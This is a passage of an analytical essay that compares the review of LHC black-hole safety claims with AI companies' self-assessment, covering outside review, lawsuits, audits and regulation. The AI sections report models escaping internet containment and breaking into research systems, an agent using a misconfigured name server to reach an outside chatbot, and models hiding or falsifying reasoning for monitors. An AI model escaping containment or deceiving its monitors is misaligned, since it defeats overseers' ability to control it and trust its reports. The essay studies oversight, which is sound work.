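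But the method is easy to abuse. In the discussion under its 2012 letter, LHC-Critique summarised the Oxford paper, added its own doubts about the physics, and reported that many "pragmatic" critics thought the risk might not be far below 1 percent. Nothing in the paper supports that figure. LHC-Critique itself reported that Ord had put the chance of disaster between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million.

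The paper's practical advice does not depend on any of these numbers. Ord and colleagues recommend that others repeat the calculations independently, and that two teams of experts compete. A "blue" team would try to assess the risk objectively, while a "red" team would try to show that the danger was real. The teams would criticise each other's work over several rounds and revise their models each time. The physicist Francesco Calogero had suggested this in 2000.

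Something like a red-team/blue-team review happened by accident when Plaga attacked the white-dwarf argument and Giddings and Mangano replied. The exchange took only weeks but left his simpler objection, about very light black holes, unanswered. A formal procedure would have required the blue team to answer it.

### Could judges do better?

Johnson wanted the courts to review CERN's safety claims. He argues that judges can examine the people and institutions behind a safety claim, even though they cannot settle a dispute about extra dimensions. He compares this to the investigation of the *Columbia* space shuttle disaster, which blamed NASA's culture as well as the piece of foam that broke the shuttle's heat shield. A judge could order CERN to hand over documents and could question its scientists under oath.

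In 2009, Johnson proposed four lines of inquiry for a court. It would ask whether the underlying theory was new or still in dispute, whether the work was likely to contain errors or untested assumptions, whether there was groupthink or a similar failing, and whether there was self-interest. *Uncertain Risk, Science Experiments, and the Courts* (Johnson, 2022) made lack of independence a separate category and added fraud. It also stated that no credible source considers a black-hole disaster likely. Johnson took no position on whether a court should stop the LHC.

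Johnson's best evidence is the history of the safety argument, which he returned to in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). In 1999 physicists said that no collider of the foreseeable future could make a black hole. Theories with extra dimensions undermined that claim in 2001. CERN's 2003 report relied on Hawking radiation to make any black hole evaporate, but William Unruh, a leading expert on the subject, questioned Hawking radiation a year later. By 2008 the case rested on the survival of white dwarfs. The reasons changed twice in nine years while the conclusion stayed the same. That should make an outsider suspicious, but it is also what one would expect if the conclusion were true and physicists kept improving the argument for it.

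There is precedent for stopping an activity before anyone gets hurt. In 1946 an American appeals court sided with a railway that wanted to stop a coal company from removing the pillars that held up its mine, although experts were evenly split on whether there was a danger of landslides. But landslides are familiar, so the judges could compare the experts' claims with experience.

Don Lincoln, a physicist at Fermilab, feared that an adversarial trial would reward "a silver tongue instead of a scientific fact". Ellis did not see how a court could avoid asking whether the science was right. He has a point, because Johnson's test does not easily distinguish a dangerous project from a safe one. Every large experiment has heavy sunk costs, loyal staff and untested assumptions, so a harmless collider would do just as badly on the test. Such findings would justify a closer look at the physics, but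 not a permanent ban. Arvidsson (2023), in *Safeguarding the Far Future*, takes this more modest position. He builds on Johnson's categories to judge whether a risk assessment is reliable enough, but does not call for an automatic ban if it is not, or insist that a court make the judgment.

### The lawsuits

No court used Johnson's method. In March 2008 Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho filed a lawsuit in Hawaii against CERN, Fermilab and two American government agencies, arguing that American law required an environmental assessment before the government took part in the project. Judge Helen Gillmor dismissed the case that September because the American contribution was too small to count as a "major federal action". She said the debate was "of concern to more than just the physicists", but thought it belonged in politics. Wagner appealed, and in August 2010 the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals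 ruled that he had no standing, because a speculative fear is not an injury, and that an American order would not have stopped CERN.

European plaintiffs also failed. A Swiss court dismissed a suit in 2008 because CERN's treaty with Switzerland protects it from legal proceedings there. CERN's Council can waive that immunity. The European Court of Human Rights refused an urgent request from Markus Goritschnig in a short email that gave no reasons.

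In Germany, the plaintiff tried to force the government to use its seat on CERN's Council against the experiments. The Federal Constitutional Court refused to take up the complaint in February 2010. It said that general distrust of the laws of physics was not enough, and that the size of the feared disaster did not excuse the plaintiff from explaining coherently how it could happen. Johnson would let weaknesses in CERN's procedure raise a serious question, whereas the German judges wanted the plaintiff to give a plausible account of the danger first.

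The administrative court in Cologne rejected a related suit in January 2011. According to critics, the judges remarked that it should be possible to discuss the safety questions at a "safety conference". Less than two weeks before the ruling, Rössler had appealed to German courts to require such a conference. The remark did not oblige CERN or the German government to do anything, but critics went on to cite it as a court's call for a conference. The higher administrative court in Münster rejected the claim against the government in October 2012.

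### What an outside review could have added

The best argument for an outside review comes from RHIC, an earlier collider at Brookhaven, where an outsider found errors in the safety reports. One group of physicists concluded that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years. Adrian Kent, a quantum physicist at Cambridge, showed that their calculation was compatible with a high probability of disaster over that period. A second group had described a risk of up to 1 in 5,000, under one set of assumptions, as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". With 6.5 billion people alive, that upper limit corresponds to 1.3 million expected deaths. After Kent's criticism, the second group lowered the figure to 1 in 50,000 and stopped saying what level of risk was acceptable.

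Kent knew no more about strangelets than the authors did, but he noticed that they had misunderstood what their numbers meant for the public, the kind of mistake specialists can easily miss when they review one another. He wanted independent experts to assess such experiments before construction begins, when a bad result could still change the plans. Mangano's slides quote a stronger proposal, for a US federal board with the power to forbid dangerous research.

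The main difficulty is finding experts who are independent of CERN. LHC-Critique quoted a *Technology Review* blog that called for a team with "no professional or financial links to CERN", but CERN says that half the world's particle physicists come there for their research. A panel with no such links might lack the knowledge to find a subtle error. It could still have included astronomers, statisticians and specialists in gravity, and it could have questioned particle physicists in public without letting them write the verdict.

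Some critics would have rejected any verdict but their own, and CERN had reason to fear that a hearing would make weak theories look respectable. Those are good reasons not to let Rössler set the agenda, but less convincing reasons to avoid an outside review altogether. CERN also had time for one. Soon after the first beam in September 2008, a faulty electrical connection led to severe damage to the collider, and repairs delayed the first collisions by more than a year. An outside panel could have worked during the repairs without delaying the collider further.

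## How far does the episode apply to AI companies that assess their own models?

The LHC dispute is more useful as a guide to who should check a safety claim than to whether advanced AI is dangerous. AI companies, like CERN, write their own safety assessments and choose most of the outsiders who review them. But unlike CERN, which could cite cosmic-ray collisions in nature as evidence of safety, they have no comparable natural record, and many of their employees think the danger is real.

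### Earlier comparisons

Few authors have compared the two cases, and none seems to have published a detailed comparison of the review procedures. In *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023), Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, likened talk of "God-like AI" to the alarm over the LHC, nicknamed the "God machine". Omaar presented the fear of black holes as a fantasy that the media spread and experts "indulged".

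The examples do not support the charge against the experts. One is a 2001 paper in which Steven Giddings and Scott Thomas called future colliders "black hole factories". They expected the black holes to evaporate at once, and Giddings later helped to provide some of the best reasons not to worry by showing that even stable ones would be harmless. The other example, from 2000, is by Francesco Calogero, who proposed that rival teams should argue over the risk.

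But Omaar is right that the collider was almost certainly never dangerous, and that vivid scenarios and wide press coverage were not evidence of danger. Anyone who wants to stop AI development because of a scenario alone is in much the same position as Otto Rössler.

Max Tegmark, whose work with Nick Bostrom on vacuum decay supported CERN's case, prefers a different precedent, the first nuclear test in 1945. Before that test, physicists calculated whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere. According to The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025), Tegmark urged AI companies to make a similar calculation before they release all-powerful systems. He estimated a 90 percent probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat. His demand is reasonable, but his estimate is much less solid than the wartime one, because the physicists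 could work from known nuclear physics, while Tegmark had to assume how well people could oversee a system more capable than themselves.

### Evidence

CERN could point to the survival of white dwarfs, which anyone could check. Nothing similar exists for a new AI model. The safe use of earlier models is some evidence that a new one is safe, but that evidence weakens the more the new model's abilities differ from theirs.

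AI companies therefore have to build their case from tests and safeguards. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, wants to do this with safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about risk like those used in other hazardous industries. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), the company calls them an "aspirational north star" and admits that they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because complex new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

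OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* followed in November. It divides a model's life into research, internal use and public release. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news summary, a safety review has to assess both the model and its safeguards before the model moves to the next stage. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the model.

During research, OpenAI relies on keeping a model off the internet and monitoring what it does, because it does not yet trust alignment (training a model to act as its developers intend) to prevent harm. OpenAI then tests the model's alignment and how easily monitors can follow its behaviour before employees can use it in their ordinary work, where it can reach the internet, the company's source code and its internal messages. One test replays records of past programming work to see how the model would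 act. More tests follow before public release, including third-party tests for the most capable models.

The containment this argument relies on has already failed twice. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI models got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into some of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI then tightened its controls. On 20 September, an agent in training exploited a misconfigured name server and sent a question to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job.

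These failures are directly relevant to the Oxford formula for flawed arguments. Ord and his colleagues had to use error rates from medicine, but OpenAI now has its own containment record, with two failures in less than three months. Neither came close to a global catastrophe, so they provide little evidence about how likely disaster is when containment fails. Still, they make it unreasonable to treat a containment failure as a one in 10,000 event.

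Tests of a model's behaviour have a further weakness, because the model may act differently when it is monitored. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports researchers' accounts of advanced internal models that hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the monitors. Astronomers did not have this problem with white dwarfs, which do not change when someone studies them.

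AI companies have one advantage over CERN. A black hole inside the Earth might have given no warning until it was too late, whereas AI failures have so far been small enough to study and correct. The September escape led OpenAI to pause the training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and to add two independent layers of blocking. Companies keep this advantage only while the failures stay small and the monitors catch them.

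### Access

CERN published its whole argument, although late. Rainer Plaga could challenge it without visiting the laboratory, because the calculations were in the papers and the stars they relied on were in astronomers' catalogues. An outsider who wants to check an AI company's argument needs the model, its training records and the logs of its behaviour, all of which the company controls.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names four outside organisations that will work inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, they can use source code, training data, monitoring systems and unfinished versions of models, depending on the assessment, and can talk to the researchers responsible.

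Apollo will send six people for four months to find out whether models could secretly work against their developers. It will examine four claims:

- Training did not reward such behaviour.
- Demanding tests do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

METR will search OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and error, with rewards) for misbehaviour that the company's own tests and monitors missed. METR can set its own priorities within the agreed access. This is closer to Calogero's red team than anything CERN arranged, because OpenAI has asked outsiders to look for specific failures.

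The arrangement also has some of the weaknesses of CERN's review. OpenAI chose the assessors, much as CERN's Council chose its Scientific Policy Committee. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The protocols provide for conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. A similar disclosure rule at CERN would have drawn attention to Giddings's visiting position there.

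Apollo will publish two reports, including a list of the questions it could not assess. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, even evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the cuts weaken its case. Its staff will therefore know far more about OpenAI's models than any outside critic knew about the LHC, although readers will be able to check far less of their work than of the critics'. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but says it falls short of a promise that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made on 12 September to give evaluators the same access as employees.

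Governments test models too. Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, has examined several companies' models before release, with their agreement. By the end of 2025, it had found ways around the safeguards of every system it had tested.

Outside groups also grade the companies. *Lab Safety Culture*, a survey of the field, reports that the Future of Life Institute gave no company more than a C+ overall in its Winter 2025 index, and gave every one a D or an F for existential safety. SaferAI rated no company's risk management better than "weak" in 2025. Like Mark Leggett's score for CERN, these grades measure procedures, not danger. But they matter more than his score did, because an AI company with poor procedures has no independent physical argument for safety.

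### Insiders

The physicists who reviewed the LHC agreed that it was safe, so critics had to explain why anyone should believe a few dissenters over nearly everyone who understood the subject. The AI case differs because the dissent comes from inside the companies.

Mills spoke to more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates at OpenAI and Anthropic. They said many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release their strongest internal models. Some thought the problem could be solved, while others wanted to stop training new models. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe", and that it may hold back even if doing so hurts the company.

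The sources are anonymous, and "many employees" is not a measured share. A sceptic could also say that warnings about a product's power help to sell it. That motive explains a chief executive's speech better than an employee's complaint to a reporter, and it does not explain decisions that delay a company's own work. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run in August while it strengthened its safeguards.

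The best reason for trusting CERN's review despite its flaws was that informed people had examined the argument closely and agreed with it. That reason doesn't carry over to AI companies whose own insiders have doubts, although insiders can be wrong about danger as well as safety.

They also change the purpose of an outside review. Johnson worried that CERN's physicists might deceive themselves. Some of Mills's sources worry instead that staff can see the risk but executives will choose profits anyway. A reviewer could help by giving those employees a way to be heard. The terms of Apollo's assessment make this difficult, because Apollo cannot publish information from its conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may report the refusal and how it limits the conclusions.

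### Authority

At CERN, the Council clearly had the power to stop the collider. Critics called it the laboratory's "supreme controlling body" in one of their appeals on the Lifeboat Foundation's blog. Its delegates answered to governments outside the laboratory.

At OpenAI, the decision belongs mainly to the company. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the leadership can approve or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees those decisions. A central control system now lets the company stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, even if the researcher's own program has no way to stop it. However, OpenAI cannot stop its competitors, who may gain from any pause, whereas CERN had no rival about to reach the same energy.

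The White House has tried to add voluntary outside checks on AI companies. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an accord with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, the chipmaker Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that each company promised to set up internal controls, have an independent auditor assess whether they work, and form a board committee to read the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding". *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have agreed to hire the auditors by 31 December and have set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. The auditors may find serious faults, but under the accord each company decides what to do about them.

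Some opponents have gone to court, as the LHC's critics did. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026). They rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a court forbid unlawful business practices. They allege five such practices, including building AI that improves itself and developing superintelligence (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI*, 2026). They also accuse the companies of creating a public nuisance (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, 2026). By 13 November, no defendant had filed a response and no court had ruled.

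The plaintiffs start from a stronger position than Walter Wagner did in Hawaii. The court has jurisdiction over the companies, and the plaintiffs can cite past attacks by AI models as well as warnings from the companies' own leaders. They may still lack standing, because this law requires a private plaintiff to have lost money or property as a result of the challenged practice. California's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an organisation can sometimes count the staff time it spends countering the practice as such a loss. Persuading a judge that past break-ins justify a ban on future models would also be difficult.

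Florida has made a narrower request, closer to what LHC-Critique wanted from CERN. In September, in an existing lawsuit over ChatGPT's safety, the state asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. The motion was still pending in mid-November, according to Claims Journal. A court could grant it without deciding how dangerous the models are, and judges are better suited to such a request than to a scientific dispute.

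Legislation has moved more slowly than the voluntary schemes. California's frontier AI law of 2025 requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and to disclose how far outsiders took part, but it does not require them to use outsiders. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane 2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs acknowledged that the leading companies "largely set their own rules" and asked Congress for mandatory national requirements, including independent assessment. He also endorsed four California bills that were then awaiting the governor's signature, one on gene synthesis and three on assessing or auditing AI. SB 813 would create a process for designating qualified assessors, and AB 1405 would set rules for the independence of AI auditors, but as he describes them, neither would oblige a company to hire these people. SB 1119 would require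 independent audits, but only to protect children and teenagers who use companion chatbots.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks, but it allows internal testing. Companies that sign a voluntary code of practice also promise to use independent evaluators for such models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find qualified people. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025.

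These rules also leave a gap before release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company follows the Californian and European laws, covers publicly released models, but covers models used internally only in some cases. The July break-in and the September escape both happened during testing or training, so an outside assessment that began at release would have come too late for either.
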